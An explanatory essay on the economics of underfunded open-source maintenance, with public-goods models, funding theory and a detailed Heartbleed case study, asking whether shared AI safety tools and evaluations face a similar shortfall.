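# Underfunded open-source maintenance, from Heartbleed to the xz backdoor, and whether shared AI safety work faces the same shortfall

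## Open-source software, maintenance and the public-good argument

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, use, change and share, usually free of charge. Phones, banks, hospitals and government websites run on it, usually as components of other products. Small groups of people, often unpaid, maintain many of these components. Since 2014, a series of serious security flaws in such components has led engineers, researchers and public funders to ask whether the users of shared software pay too little for its upkeep.

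Open-source sharing depends on licences. *The Open Source Definition* (Open Source Initiative, 2006) lists ten conditions a licence must meet. Users must be able to get the source code, modify it and redistribute the result. The licence may not discriminate against any person, group or field of work, including business. A licence that let students use the code for free but charged banks for it would not qualify.

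### Components, maintainers and upkeep

Programmers seldom write a whole application themselves. They use existing components, such as a framework that gives the program its basic structure, a database for its records, and libraries, which are packages of code for one job such as drawing charts or handling logins. A component that another program needs in order to work is called a dependency. *Roads and Bridges*, Eghbal's 2016 report for the Ford Foundation on the people who write and maintain this code, describes a team at a coding school that built a way to order Uber cars from the chat program Slack. The work took 48 hours because free libraries supplied much of the code. A freelance developer maintained one of those libraries, which looks up street addresses and map coordinates.

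Dependencies have dependencies of their own. An application that uses 20 libraries, each of which needs ten more, can rest on 220 components, of which its programmers chose 20. Few people think about the rest until something breaks. In March 2016 the developer Azer Koçulu, after a trademark dispute with npm, a service through which JavaScript programmers share packages, withdrew everything he had published there, including left-pad, a package a few lines long. Hundreds of other projects used it, and so many of them stopped working properly that npm restored it against his will. Authors often know as little about their users, Eghbal notes, because they have no clear data on who has built what on their code. Without that data, they could not bill users even if the licence allowed it.

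A maintainer is a person with authority to accept changes to a project and release new versions. Maintenance is reviewing, repairing, testing and updating existing software, as distinct from adding features. Geiger, Howard and Irani (2021), in *The Labor of Maintaining and Scaling Free and Open-Source Software Projects*, interviewed 37 current and former maintainers and contributors. They found that maintainers answer users' questions and organise other contributors, as well as fixing bugs, patching security holes and keeping up with changes in the software their projects depend on. When a project has a handful of users, a request for help is a welcome sign of interest, but with millions of users there are so many requests that somebody has to set up rules and roles for sorting them. If maintainers put off that organising, tasks pile up, which Geiger and colleagues call "scalar debt". The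 interviews are good evidence of what the work consists of, but they can't reliably show how many projects are overloaded, because the researchers chose interviewees for variety rather than at random.

Maintenance has no end date. A program must be updated to stay compatible as the components around it change, and to withstand new methods of attack. In *A case for funding Open Source*, Zhao relays a comparison between a maintainer and a writer who must edit the same book every day, forever, long after receiving the rewards of publishing it.

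In 2013, volunteers ran RubyGems.org, the site from which most Ruby programmers fetch their libraries. The Ford Foundation's *Every day we rely on digital infrastructure built by volunteers* recounts that somebody noticed a serious security flaw there on a working day, but the repair had to wait for the weekend because everyone who maintained the site had a full-time job. According to Eghbal, an intruder broke in before the repair, and the volunteers rebuilt the servers from scratch, some of them using their own holiday time. Dozens of other developers offered to help during the emergency, but none had the experience to be useful, and none came back once the site was running again.

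### Public goods, free riding and a maintainer's time

Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others, and if nobody can exclude people who don't pay. A street lamp is a public good because it lights the pavement for ten walkers as well as for one, including those who refused to contribute. Those who refused are free riding, which means using a public good while leaving others to pay for it. Many people can also use a club good at once, but its owner can exclude non-members. Pay-television channels are club goods, as is most commercial software, which only people who buy a licence can use.

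Released open-source code closely fits the definition of a public good. Copying it takes nothing from the person who already has it, and the licence excludes nobody. Unlike street lamps, code is easy to restrict, but its developers have chosen not to do so. Some of them, or companies working with them, restrict access to a related product instead. Eghbal observes that a firm can meter a hosting service or a database and cut off customers who do not pay, so these parts of the industry earn money. Nobody can switch off a programming language in the same way. A project's finances therefore depend a good deal on whether there is a restricted product, known as a club good, to sell alongside the free code.

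Users can deplete a maintainer's time, though not the code itself. Suppose a maintainer has five free hours a week, and each incoming report takes ten minutes to read and answer. A million silent downloads take none of that time, but thirty reports take all of it, leaving none for repairs or further reports. Eghbal made this the centre of her 2020 book *Working in Public*. In the passage that *notes on eghbal working in public* (2020) reproduces, she treats finished code as a public good and its production as a commons, like a fishery, which is open to everyone but has a stock that each user depletes, in this case attention. Danco (2020), in *Making is Show Business now*, calls the result an upside-down tragedy of the commons, because users can consume the product without limit but can exhaust its producers.

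That complaint differs from the one in her 2016 report, and it points to different remedies. Money is the remedy when too few users pay, but a maintainer who gets too many requests can also limit them by closing the discussion page or selling access to it. Scattered Thoughts' *Working in public* recommends giving the code away and charging for the developers' time, and cites the database SQLite as a project that already does so. In the podcast conversation *Learning from Open Source Communities* (Chokshi and Eghbal, 2022), Eghbal similarly says that software can be open for anyone to use without being open for everyone to help produce. But a maintainer who stops listening to users also stops hearing about security flaws, which may end up harming users.

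Users can manage a commons successfully without a government or a market to direct them. The political economist Elinor Ostrom documented fisheries and forests run this way, as Eghbal explains in *An alternate ending to the tragedy of the commons*, a post published under her present name, Asparouhova. These communities limited membership, fitted the rules to local conditions and checked that people followed them. Eghbal doubts that the lesson applies to every software project. She tells Chokshi that it suits groups whose members know one another and expect to stay, but is much less suited to a lone developer with thousands of passing users.

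### Where the diagnosis comes from

The debate draws mostly on three incidents. Heartbleed (April 2014) was a programming error in OpenSSL, the encryption library behind about two-thirds of web servers, that let outsiders read passwords and keys from a server's memory. Log4Shell (December 2021) was a flaw in Log4j, a logging library for Java programs, that let attackers run their own code on a server by getting it to log a specially written line of text. The xz backdoor (March 2024) was a hidden way into computers that a contributor planted in the compression tool xz Utils after spending about two years winning the maintainer's trust.

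The free-riding explanation appeared within weeks of Heartbleed. In a radio report that KCUR (2014) carried that April, the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten likened OpenSSL to public infrastructure without a tax base. *Heartbleed Shows Government Must Lead on Internet Security*, an expert essay in *Scientific American*, described the security of OpenSSL as a public good on which many hoped to free ride. It said that a further million or two dollars for a security audit (a planned review of code by specialists looking for vulnerabilities) "might well have prevented Heartbleed". David Chartier, who headed Codenomicon, one of the two companies whose engineers found the bug, disagreed. In the version of the radio report on KALW (2014), he denied that Heartbleed was a cautionary tale about free riders and said that all software has bugs, whoever owns it.

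Eghbal turned the explanation into a general account. She had worked in venture capital, where she noticed how much start-ups' products relied on free code, and she collected maintainers' experiences through interviews, emails and blog posts. Her central claim in *Roads and Bridges* is that everybody uses the free resource and nobody has a reason to contribute, because each expects somebody else to step in. A November 2016 article, *Addressing open source's free rider problem*, borrowed her wording, and ten years after her report Domenech Burin (2026) applies nearly the same sentence to Log4j and xz in *Measuring the Invisible*. Domenech Burin works for the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body that pays for open-source maintenance. The repetition shows how widely people in the field accept the diagnosis, but it adds little evidence, since the later writers mostly restate the reasoning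 and apply it to newer incidents.

### The argument in six steps

Spelled out in full, and extended to artificial intelligence, the argument runs as follows.

1. Shared code benefits all its users and excludes none.
2. Each user therefore pays less than the total benefit would justify.
3. The shortfall leaves maintenance undone.
4. Undone maintenance caused the famous flaws, or prolonged them.
5. More money would have prevented them.
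6. Shared alignment tools, evaluations and open-weight models have the same features.

Each step of the argument can fail on its own. Users might pay too little while every important repair still gets done. A flaw might also have got through because there were too few skilled reviewers, even though more money could not have supplied them in time.

Licences and the nature of digital copies are nearly enough to settle step 1, if that step applies only to released code and not to support, hosting or the maintainers' hours.

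Step 2 is harder to establish than it looks, because a huge total benefit does not prove underpayment. Users underpay if one more dollar of maintenance would be worth more than a dollar to all of them together and they still fail to provide it. Some accounts of what users give, including staff time, are evidence against the claim. Eghbal herself cites a Linux Foundation figure that paid developers do more than 80 percent of the work on the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, and she reports that Walmart put over $2 million into an open-source project called hapi for its own commercial reasons. A company with enough at stake will pay even if its competitors benefit for free. Eghbal places the worst shortage among mid-sized projects, which are too big to maintain in spare time and too small for corporations to notice. She also lists causes other than free riding, such as a widespread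 belief that open source is already well funded and a volunteer culture in which people avoid talking about money. If users start paying once they learn of the shortage, and keep paying, ignorance was a bigger cause than free riding.

Step 3 requires evidence that necessary work was not done. The number of developers on a project is weak evidence of this. A 2015 study from the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil, which Eghbal cites, found that 64 percent of 133 heavily used projects depended on one or two developers. That is a serious risk if one of them falls ill, but a small project may need no more people. Appirater's author told Eghbal that maintaining the library, which is used in Instagram's app, took him an hour or two a month. Backlogs, repair times and unreviewed changes are better evidence, though they too need careful interpretation. Domenech Burin (2026), in *Building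 a Method*, warns that a rise in published vulnerabilities may reflect better detection, and that a fall in code changes may mean there was less to repair.

Case histories are a natural way to test step 4. They can show when a flaw entered the code, who checked it and how long it remained a latent flaw, meaning one that has not yet caused visible harm. They should separate what caused the flaw from what let it persist, because a programmer can make a mistake in any project, while a lack of reviewers explains why nobody caught it. Chartier's objection also calls for a comparison with well-funded commercial software. If that software contains similar flaws for just as long, neglect explains less than it seems to. The xz case involved a deliberate attacker, so the question is whether exhaustion made the maintainer easier to deceive.

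Step 5 concerns something that did not happen, and the *Scientific American* estimate is an informed guess about such an event. Before-and-after figures from funded projects do not show what the funding changed. As Domenech Burin explains in *Building a Method*, funders choose their projects deliberately, several may support the same project, and conditions change in the meantime, so a study needs some estimate of how the project would have fared without the grant. *Measuring the Invisible* attempts this by combining unfunded projects into an artificial comparison project for each funded one. Even a good comparison of this sort measures activity such as code changes and releases, not whether a disaster was averted. Funding can also fail to produce any work. In 2008 the programmer Jeff Atwood gave $5,000 unconditionally to the developer of a project called ScrewTurn Wiki. Eghbal recounts that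 several months later the developer had not touched the money and asked Atwood for suggestions.

Step 6 is an analogy that has to hold separately for alignment tools, evaluations and open-weight models. An alignment tool is software used to study or correct whether an AI model behaves as intended. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and an open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Testing the analogy requires evidence, for each, of whether its makers can stop others from using it, whether one party's use leaves less for the rest, and who pays for upkeep now. The analogy would weaken if a few large AI developers had enough at stake to fund this work for their own sake, as companies do with Linux. It would also weaken if evaluation makers could keep their tests private and charge for access, which would turn a public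 good into a club good.

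## What economic theory predicts about paying for shared software

Users underpay for shared code as long as one more dollar of maintenance would be worth more than a dollar to all of them together, so they should stop where the last dollar is worth exactly a dollar. The economist Paul Samuelson gave this rule its mathematical form in 1954, in "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure", building on 75 years of work by Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers. If MB is marginal benefit (what one more unit is worth to a user) and MC is marginal cost (what that unit costs to produce), the condition for n users is

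MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

The rule adds up all users' benefits because one repair to shared code serves everyone who runs it. A self-interested user counts only their own marginal benefit and stops paying once it falls to the marginal cost.

### Four hundred firms and one library

An invented example shows how far apart those two stopping points can be. Suppose 400 firms use the same library, and each gains 5,000·ln(G) dollars a year, where G is the total they all spend on its maintenance. The natural logarithm, ln, makes returns diminish, because every doubling of G is worth the same amount to a firm, about $3,466, whether spending rises from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $1 million to $2 million. One more dollar of spending is worth 5,000/G dollars to each firm.

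A firm deciding for itself pays only while that figure is above $1, so spending stops at G = $5,000, whether one firm pays all of it or each puts in $12.50. Samuelson's condition is 400 × 5,000/G = 1, which gives G = $2 million, or $5,000 per firm. At that level each firm would get about $30,000 a year more from the library than at G = $5,000, and the group would be about $10 million a year better off after paying for it. Yet a firm that dropped out would save $5,000 and lose only about $12.50 in benefit.

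With 4,000 firms, the voluntary total would still be $5,000, while the right amount would rise to $20 million. Varian shows in *System Reliability and Free Riding* that the same pattern holds generally when users are identical and their efforts simply add up. The voluntary total stays the same as the group grows, while the optimum rises, so gaining users doesn't by itself bring a library more money.

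The size of the funding gap depends on how much users benefit from each additional dollar of maintenance, and nobody has measured this for a real library. A small, finished library might need $5,000 of work a year and gain nothing from more. Its users could then free ride on one another and still provide the optimal amount of funding.

### One user with a lot at stake

If a cloud company that gains 1,000,000·ln(G) joins them, it will pay until 1,000,000/G = 1, which is when the total reaches $1 million. Raising the total from $5,000 to $1 million costs the company $995,000 and brings it about $5.3 million. The same spending would bring a small firm only about $26,500. The 400 small firms now pay nothing, since another dollar of funding is worth half a cent to each of them. The optimum has risen to $3 million, so the library gets a third of the optimal amount, up from a four-hundredth.

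The economist Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough to provide the good even if it has to pay the whole cost. The companies that pay for most of the work on the Linux kernel seem to be in roughly this position. The mid-sized projects where Eghbal saw the worst shortage may be the ones with no such member. Nearly everyone free rides in both cases, so the number of free riders is a poor measure of neglect. Olson also argued that inequality can help, and a model by Bardhan and co-authors (2007) reproduces this result. In it, moving wealth from poorer non-contributors to richer players increases the amount of the public good.

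Adding a second large user can reduce total funding. Suppose a second cloud company gains 900,000·ln(G). If both companies decide at the same time, the larger one pays its $1 million. But if the larger company can credibly announce first that it will pay nothing, the other will pay $900,000, leaving the larger company about $900,000 better off than if it had paid. Varian shows that total effort is never higher when parties decide in turn than when they decide at the same time, and may be lower.

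Olson expected large groups in which no member gains enough to pay for the shared good alone to need selective incentives, which are private benefits that go only to those who contribute. In his account, the American Medical Association lobbied for all doctors but kept its members by offering journals and help against malpractice suits. An open-source project can similarly keep its code free while offering paying companies a support contract or a vote on its plans.

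### When the weakest component matters most

So far a dollar of maintenance has counted the same wherever it went. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways, and Varian applied the idea to computer systems. In Varian's model two parties choose efforts x₁ and x₂, and the system works with probability P(F), where F depends on both efforts. Party i receives vᵢ if the system works and pays cᵢ per unit of effort, so its expected payoff is P(F)·vᵢ − cᵢ·xᵢ. There are three versions of F:

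- Total effort: F = x₁ + x₂. The strength of a city wall depends on the combined work of its builders.
- Weakest link: F is the smaller of the two. The wall is only as good as its lowest point.
- Best shot: F is the larger of the two. The city has several walls, and only the highest matters.

Routine upkeep of one library is close to the total-effort case, because each person's hours of testing or review add to everyone else's. The party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost then does all the work, like the cloud company above. Varian notes that this may be the wrong party. Suppose a company values a working library at 100 and its engineers cost 2 per unit of effort, while the maintainer, who knows the code, values it at 10 and costs 1. The company's engineers do the work because its ratio is higher (50 against 10), although the maintainer could do it for half the price. This is an argument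 for companies to pay existing maintainers instead of assigning their own staff.

Some jobs within a library are best-shot. Once somebody has written a good fix for a known bug, a second fix adds nothing. Hirshleifer found that underprovision is worse under best shot than when efforts add up. In Varian's model the two cases give the same result, because only one party contributes even when efforts add up.

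A product built from many libraries is closer to a weakest link, since an intruder needs only one way in. Suppose each of the 400 firms maintains one of 400 components in a system they all use, and each gains 5,000·ln(m) dollars, where m is the smallest amount spent on any component. A firm that spends too little now reduces its own benefit as well as everyone else's, so it will match the others' spending up to $5,000. That is also the best amount for the group, because raising m by a dollar costs the firms $400 in total and is worth 400 × 5,000/m, which exceeds $400 until m reaches $5,000. The firms no longer have a reason to free ride, but they have to coordinate. If the other 399 spend $1,000 each, the last firm gains nothing by spending more.

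Hirshleifer likewise concluded that public goods are less underprovided when they depend on the weakest link. He used this to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when one person's failure can doom everyone. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) supports the ranking. When players moved in turn, they free rode least under weakest link and most under best shot.

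This encouraging result applies poorly to open source, because it depends on every component's maintainer having a similar stake in the whole system. A volunteer who maintains a small library gets almost nothing from the banks that run it. Varian shows that when stakes differ, the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines the reliability of the entire system. If one of the 400 gains only 100·ln(m), it stops spending at $100, and the rest have no reason to spend more than $100 on their own components. A system with more components is more likely to have a maintainer like that. Accordingly, Varian finds that adding parties makes a system more reliable under total effort and less reliable under weakest link.

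Somebody else could pay for the weak component. If the other 399 components were already funded at $5,000 each, any one firm would gain about $19,600 by putting up the missing $4,900, so the group would be privileged in Olson's sense. But the firm would have to know which component was weak, and companies often don't know most of what their software depends on. A good list of dependencies might help more here than a larger fund, because spending on components that are already strong achieves nothing until somebody strengthens the weakest one.

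Neither form fits perfectly. One careless change can let an attacker exploit a library that many people have reviewed well, and a flaw in a component that outsiders can't reach may never cause harm.

Varian also adds an attacker, so that reliability depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If the defender has the lower cost relative to what is at stake, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter attacks. If the attacker has the advantage, the defender must make the maximum effort and the attacks continue. With each new user of a widely used free library, an attacker has more to gain from a break-in, while the volunteer's own benefit stays about the same.

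Legal liability is one way to make a party count other people's losses. Varian finds that when reliability depends on total effort, the efficient fine equals everyone else's losses and falls on whoever can prevent failure at the lowest cost. When reliability depends on the weakest link, efficiency requires a negligence rule, under which a party pays only if it took less than due care. The person who can prevent flaws in a free library at the lowest cost is often its unpaid maintainer, who could respond to a fine by quitting, which the model doesn't account for.

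### What happens when a funder steps in

A foundation or government can pay where users don't, but existing donors may then give less. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian found in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986) that a small transfer of wealth among people who already give leaves the total unchanged, because those who lose money cut their gifts by exactly as much as the others raise theirs. A small tax on givers, spent on the same good, also leaves the total unchanged. Andreoni and Bergstrom explain in *Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods?* (1996) that givers see where their tax has gone and reduce their own contributions by the same amount.

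This offsetting stops once the tax exceeds what somebody was giving voluntarily, since a gift can't fall below zero. It also fails, as Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, stress, as soon as a transfer involves people who give nothing. Most users of open-source code give nothing, so they have nothing to withdraw. If a foundation grants $500,000 to the library with 400 equal users, it displaces at most the $5,000 they were spending, or 1 percent of the grant. If a cloud company is already paying $1 million, the same grant lets it cut its payment to $500,000, and the library is no better off. Crowding out between donors should therefore be slight at neglected projects and could be heavy at projects with a corporate sponsor. (The example exaggerates the second effect, because a firm in it never buys more maintenance when it gets richer.)

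The form of the grant matters too. Here is what the cloud company does when a funder gives $1 million outright, and when the funder matches its payments dollar for dollar:

| Funder's offer | Company pays | Funder pays | Total maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | $0 | $1 million |
| Outright gift | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Dollar-for-dollar match | $1 million | $1 million | $2 million |

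The match works because it halves the company's price for a dollar of maintenance. Andreoni and Bergstrom prove more generally that if people want more of both public and private goods as they get richer, a higher subsidy rate always increases the supply of the public good. In another case they describe, small subsidies achieve nothing because the government has a fixed budget and spends whatever it doesn't pay out in subsidies on the same good. Each matching dollar then replaces one that would have arrived anyway. A fund that has already set aside money for a project therefore gains little by relabeling part of it as a match.

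Faias and colleagues describe another possibility, which Cornes and Sandler worked out. If only one of three people contributes to a public good, and that person receives a dollar from each of the other two, the contributor will give more. If the extra contribution is worth over a dollar to each of the others, everybody gains. An industry levy paid to the company that already maintains a library would follow the same logic. The example also fits a result that *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) lists among the surprises of the 1986 paper, that making incomes more equal can reduce the supply of a public good.

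Real people give more steadily than these models allow. In the laboratory, as Andreoni reports in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, a tax spent on the shared good displaced only part of voluntary giving, and the taxed subjects were more cooperative than the rest. He had already objected to the theory's account of large groups. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that it implies a share of contributors shrinking to zero as the population grows, which is plainly not how charity works. He concluded that people must get something for themselves out of contributing. (Whether payment weakens a developer's own motivation is a separate matter, which statistical studies can address better.)

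### What contributors get for themselves

In *The Simple Economics of Open Source*, Lerner and Tirole (2000) asked why thousands of top programmers would contribute freely to a public good. They doubted that altruism was the reason, since many of the beneficiaries are well-off people or Fortune 500 companies. Their main answer was that open-source work can help programmers' careers. The work is public and carries the programmer's name, so it can show other programmers and future employers how good that person is. Lerner and Tirole relied on three projects, Apache, Perl and Sendmail, and did no statistical tests, so their paper offers an explanation that fits some well-known successes.

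Two of those successes also began with a programmer's own needs. Larry Wall wrote the programming language Perl in 1987 because his employer, the computer maker Burroughs, had him synchronising two computers and producing reports on them. Brian Behlendorf, who ran the web server for *Wired* magazine's site, started Apache with six other developers after the University of Illinois team behind their existing server software was slow to respond to suggestions. By September 1999 Apache ran 55 percent of publicly visible web servers.

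Bessen (2008) argues in *Open Source Software* that complex programs have so many possible uses that no standard product can serve them all, and that open code lets users build the versions they want. Eric von Hippel and Georg von Krogh describe a "private-collective" model, in which the code is a public good but only contributors get the learning and enjoyment that come from writing it. A company may also contribute because it sells something, such as hosting or hardware, that works better when the free code does.

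Johnson (2001), in *Economics of Open Source Software*, formally modeled development for own use, with each user who can program deciding whether to write software that everyone will then share. A larger community pools more skill but also gives each member more reason to wait for somebody else. Johnson (2002), in *Open Source Software*, used this approach to explain why some useful programs never get written. For example, a program is likely to go unwritten if it would help a million people who can't code but no programmer in particular.

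Private gains from contributing can close most of the shortfall only if they cover nearly the whole cost. Suppose each of the 400 firms gets back 80 cents of every dollar it contributes, in easier hiring or useful experience. Each dollar then costs the firm 20 cents, and the voluntary total rises fivefold to $25,000. To reach $2 million this way, the firms would have to get back 99.75 cents of every dollar.

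Private rewards are often enough to get a new feature written. The company that needs the feature can use it at once, and the programmer can point to it in a job interview. The incentives for repair are more mixed. A company has a strong reason to fix a bug that crashes its own servers, but a latent flaw isn't yet causing anyone trouble, and a reviewer who quietly prevents one has little to show an employer. Reputation should also draw people more towards finding dramatic flaws than towards the patching and retesting that follow. Lerner and Tirole saw signs of this uneven effort in 2000, when at least some open-source projects seemed to put less work into documentation, support and backward compatibility (keeping old programs working with new versions). Sendmail's developers gave up backward compatibility to keep the program simple, partly because the specialists who ran it upgraded quickly.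 Users without that expertise would have found the change harder.

Sales of related products should reward reliability if customers can tell which products are safe, but often they can't. *An Overview of Cyber Security Funding for Open Source Software* (2024) reviews research finding that software companies treat security as a cost rather than a feature. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues, more optimistically, that companies have a direct incentive to run AI-assisted checks on the components they depend on and to contribute the fixes back. It acknowledges that companies currently contribute unevenly, and proposes that whoever finds a flaw should also pay to confirm and fix it.

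Private gains can also shrink. *Vibe coding* means telling an AI system what to build and leaving the code to it. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) presents a model in which this lowers the cost of making software but also weakens users' engagement with projects, which sustains voluntary contribution. A developer whose AI system picks the libraries may never read their documentation or learn who wrote them. The number of users could then grow while the maintainer's rewards fall.

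### From a shortfall to a flaw

Nobody can use these models to determine what caused a particular flaw. Even the optimal level of spending leaves some risk, because removing the rest would cost more than the expected harm. Suppose that level leaves each library with a 2 percent chance a year of a serious flaw coming to light. A country that relied on 500 such libraries would see about ten serious flaws a year even if nobody underpaid. A badly underfunded library might also go decades without an incident.

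An incident supports the free-riding explanation if a specific piece of work, such as a review or a test, went undone for lack of money, even though somebody was able to do it and its value to all users combined would have exceeded its cost. The explanation is harder to defend if a competent reviewer examined the faulty code and missed the error.

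## Heartbleed: the case of OpenSSL

When a web address begins with "https", the browser and the site's server use TLS (Transport Layer Security), a set of rules for checking the server's identity and agreeing on secret keys. Many web servers, mail servers, printers and firewalls use the OpenSSL library for this. The OpenSSL project began in 1998 as a continuation of an older library, SSLeay.

### A missing length check

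The flaw was in Heartbeat, a minor feature of TLS that lets either computer check that the other is still connected. One computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back. OpenSSL's code never compared the stated length with the true length. An attacker could send one byte and state its length as 64,000 bytes. The server would then copy 64,000 bytes from its memory, starting with the attacker's byte, and return them. The extra bytes might be junk, or they might include users' passwords or the private key the site uses to prove its identity. Each reply could carry at most about 64 kilobytes, because the length field has only two bytes, but the attacker could repeat the request. OpenSSL fixed the flaw by adding a check that discards any message whose stated length is too large.

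Robin Seggelmann, a German programmer who had helped write the Heartbeat specification, submitted the code. OpenSSL accepted it on 31 December 2011 and released it in March 2012. Neel Mehta of Google found the flaw on 21 March 2014. Google fixed its own servers that day and told OpenSSL's developers on 1 April. Engineers at Codenomicon independently found the flaw on 2 April, and OpenSSL released a fixed version on 7 April.

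Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, estimated that between 24 and 55 percent of the encrypted sites among the world's million most popular had been vulnerable. They could not count the vulnerable sites directly because many had patched the flaw before the scans began, two days after the disclosure. The upper limit was based on the 60 percent of encrypted sites that supported Heartbeat, 91 percent of which ran affected server software. The lower limit included only sites that ran affected software and also supported newer versions of TLS, which OpenSSL had introduced in the same release as Heartbeat. Codenomicon's figure of two-thirds was the combined market share of two server programs, Apache and Nginx, and was probably too high. At least 44 of the 100 most popular sites were vulnerable.

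Durumeric and colleagues found no attacks before the disclosure in traffic recorded at four sites, though data from four sites can't rule out a careful earlier attacker. Attempts to exploit the bug began within a day of the disclosure and came from almost 700 sources. The clean-up was expensive even where nobody had stolen anything. Sites needed new certificates (the files used to verify their identity), and other computers had to download lists of the cancelled ones. The web company Cloudflare put the cost of the extra traffic from cancelling its customers' certificates at about $400,000 a month.

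### What OpenSSL's clients paid for

Before Heartbleed was disclosed, OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations. Steve Marquess, who had set up the OpenSSL Software Foundation in 2009 to raise money for the developers, gave that figure in an open letter shortly afterward. He told LinuxInsider that the money went each year to the member who had done "the most thankless work". At the foundation's consulting rate of $250 an hour, $2,000 would have bought eight hours of review. The publicity brought in roughly 200 more donations within a week, mostly of $5 or $10, totaling about $9,000.

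The foundation also earned commercial income, though never more than $1 million a year. Support contracts started at $20,000 a year, according to Millman's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed*. Other companies hired the developers to add a feature or adapt OpenSSL to their equipment. US defence agencies paid to have a version certified under FIPS 140-2, a government standard for cryptographic software. Marquess wrote that this certification did nothing for OpenSSL's overall quality and took developers away from improving it. Almost all clients paid for a specific result, and their contracts didn't cover general code review, reorganising old code or managing releases.

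These contracts are better evidence of free riding than the donations. They show that companies and agencies knew about OpenSSL, could get a payment approved and considered its developers worth $250 an hour. These clients spent the money on work that specifically benefited them, and almost none paid for review that would have benefited every user. The support contracts came closest to an exception, because they benefited each client privately but also paid for repairs that everybody received. Marquess noted that the developers would usually have fixed those problems anyway, though perhaps more slowly.

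More money would not have produced more work immediately. In April 2014 the foundation had about $100,000 in signed contracts that nobody was free to carry out, equal to 400 hours at its usual rate. Some clients asked whether paying more would help, and Marquess had to turn them away. Most of the developers had day jobs. Only Stephen Henson worked on OpenSSL without other employment, and he supported himself through the contracts. (Marquess counted him as the project's one full-time member, while other accounts say it had none.)

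Marquess therefore asked for at least six full-time posts whose holders wouldn't have to look for commercial work. Such posts might succeed where hourly fees had failed because, as the programmer Poul-Henning Kamp wrote in *Quality Software Costs Money*, good programmers prefer stable jobs to chasing the next sponsor. Within a year OpenSSL had four people in such posts, so the kind of pay on offer had caused at least part of the shortage of skilled people.

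### Whether neglect caused the flaw

Marquess was not surprised that overworked volunteers had missed the bug. To him, "the mystery is why it hasn't happened more often". But he also wrote in his letter that the author of the faulty code was an expert on Heartbeat, and that OpenSSL's team had reviewed the code before accepting it. This complicates the simplest version of the funding argument. The reviewers might have caught the error with more time, but nobody can establish that now.

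Neglect better explains why the flaw lasted two years. Marquess told LinuxInsider that formal audits "would require funding we don't have". *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) reports that OpenSSL had almost 1,500 unaddressed bug reports and requests by then. Walden also searched the developers' notes on code changes for mentions of Coverity, a program that scans code for errors. The mentions stop in January 2009 and resume in May 2014, a month after Heartbleed was disclosed.

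An audit in 2012 would have had a reasonable chance of finding the flaw, since two separate teams found it within twelve days of each other in 2014. But an audit could also have missed it, because automatic tools had trouble detecting errors of this type, and academic researchers who had been studying OpenSSL's code for years had not found it. The companies and governments that relied on OpenSSL could have paid for an audit without waiting for the foundation to raise the money.

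Some critics put more of the blame on how the developers ran the project. In slides for a May 2014 talk, Bob Beck, a developer of the operating system OpenBSD, accused OpenSSL's developers of caring only about new features, ignoring fixes that outsiders sent in and leaving bug reports unresolved for years. His main example was OpenSSL's memory management, a problem somebody had reported four years earlier. OpenSSL kept and reused memory instead of returning it to the operating system, which hid errors from the tools programmers use to find them and made a flaw like Heartbleed harder to detect and more damaging.

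If Beck was right, a larger budget under the same management might have bought more features. But his complaints are hard to separate from the lack of money, because clients paid for features and somebody has to read an outsider's fix before merging it. Beck was also promoting a replacement for OpenSSL, though he blamed his own side too. According to *LibreSSL at BSDCan*, a set of notes on the talk, he asked why "we" had let this happen and answered that nobody had looked, or admitted to looking, because the code was too horrible.

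Kamp thought the trouble was that "no one was ever truly in charge of OpenSSL" (quoted in TechRadar's *Post-Heartbleed*). In his account, it became a dumping ground for cryptographic experiments, and then the default choice because it contained everything. He also suspected that people chose it because nobody would get fired for doing so. His proposed remedy, having companies pay maintainers directly, was nevertheless close to Marquess's. He calculated that $2,000 a year bought about 20 hours of a good programmer's attention for more than half a million lines of code.

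Kamp had tried this with Varnish, a program that speeds up the delivery of web pages. Smaller companies paid him for about 950 hours of work in a typical year, while the large corporations that relied heavily on Varnish, with one exception, gave nothing. He argued that the chief executive or technical head of a small company often knows which free software it uses, while in a large company a request for money gets lost before it reaches anyone who can approve it. He didn't think the large companies were counting on others to pay. The result is the same as free riding, but a better-informed manager might be enough to change it.

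A lack of alternatives is a weaker explanation. Durumeric and colleagues list several other encryption libraries, including GnuTLS and Mozilla's NSS, that either rejected the malformed messages or didn't support Heartbeat. Users had these other choices but mostly stayed with OpenSSL. A rich owner didn't guarantee safe code either. In February 2014 Apple had to fix "goto fail", a serious error in its own TLS software. One flaw at Apple isn't enough to tell whether well-funded libraries have fewer flaws, but it supports Chartier's point about bugs in all software.

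### LibreSSL and BoringSSL

Some users responded by forking OpenSSL, which means copying its code and developing the copy as a separate program. Beck and other OpenBSD developers created a fork called LibreSSL, intended as a drop-in replacement for OpenSSL. They said that OpenSSL's memory management, more than Heartbleed itself, had made them decide to do it. In about a month they deleted 90,000 of the 388,000 lines of C code, including support for obsolete operating systems. They also removed the FIPS mode, the part of OpenSSL that government clients had spent money on. LibreSSL's developers soon named stable funding as their biggest challenge, a difficulty OpenSSL had also had.

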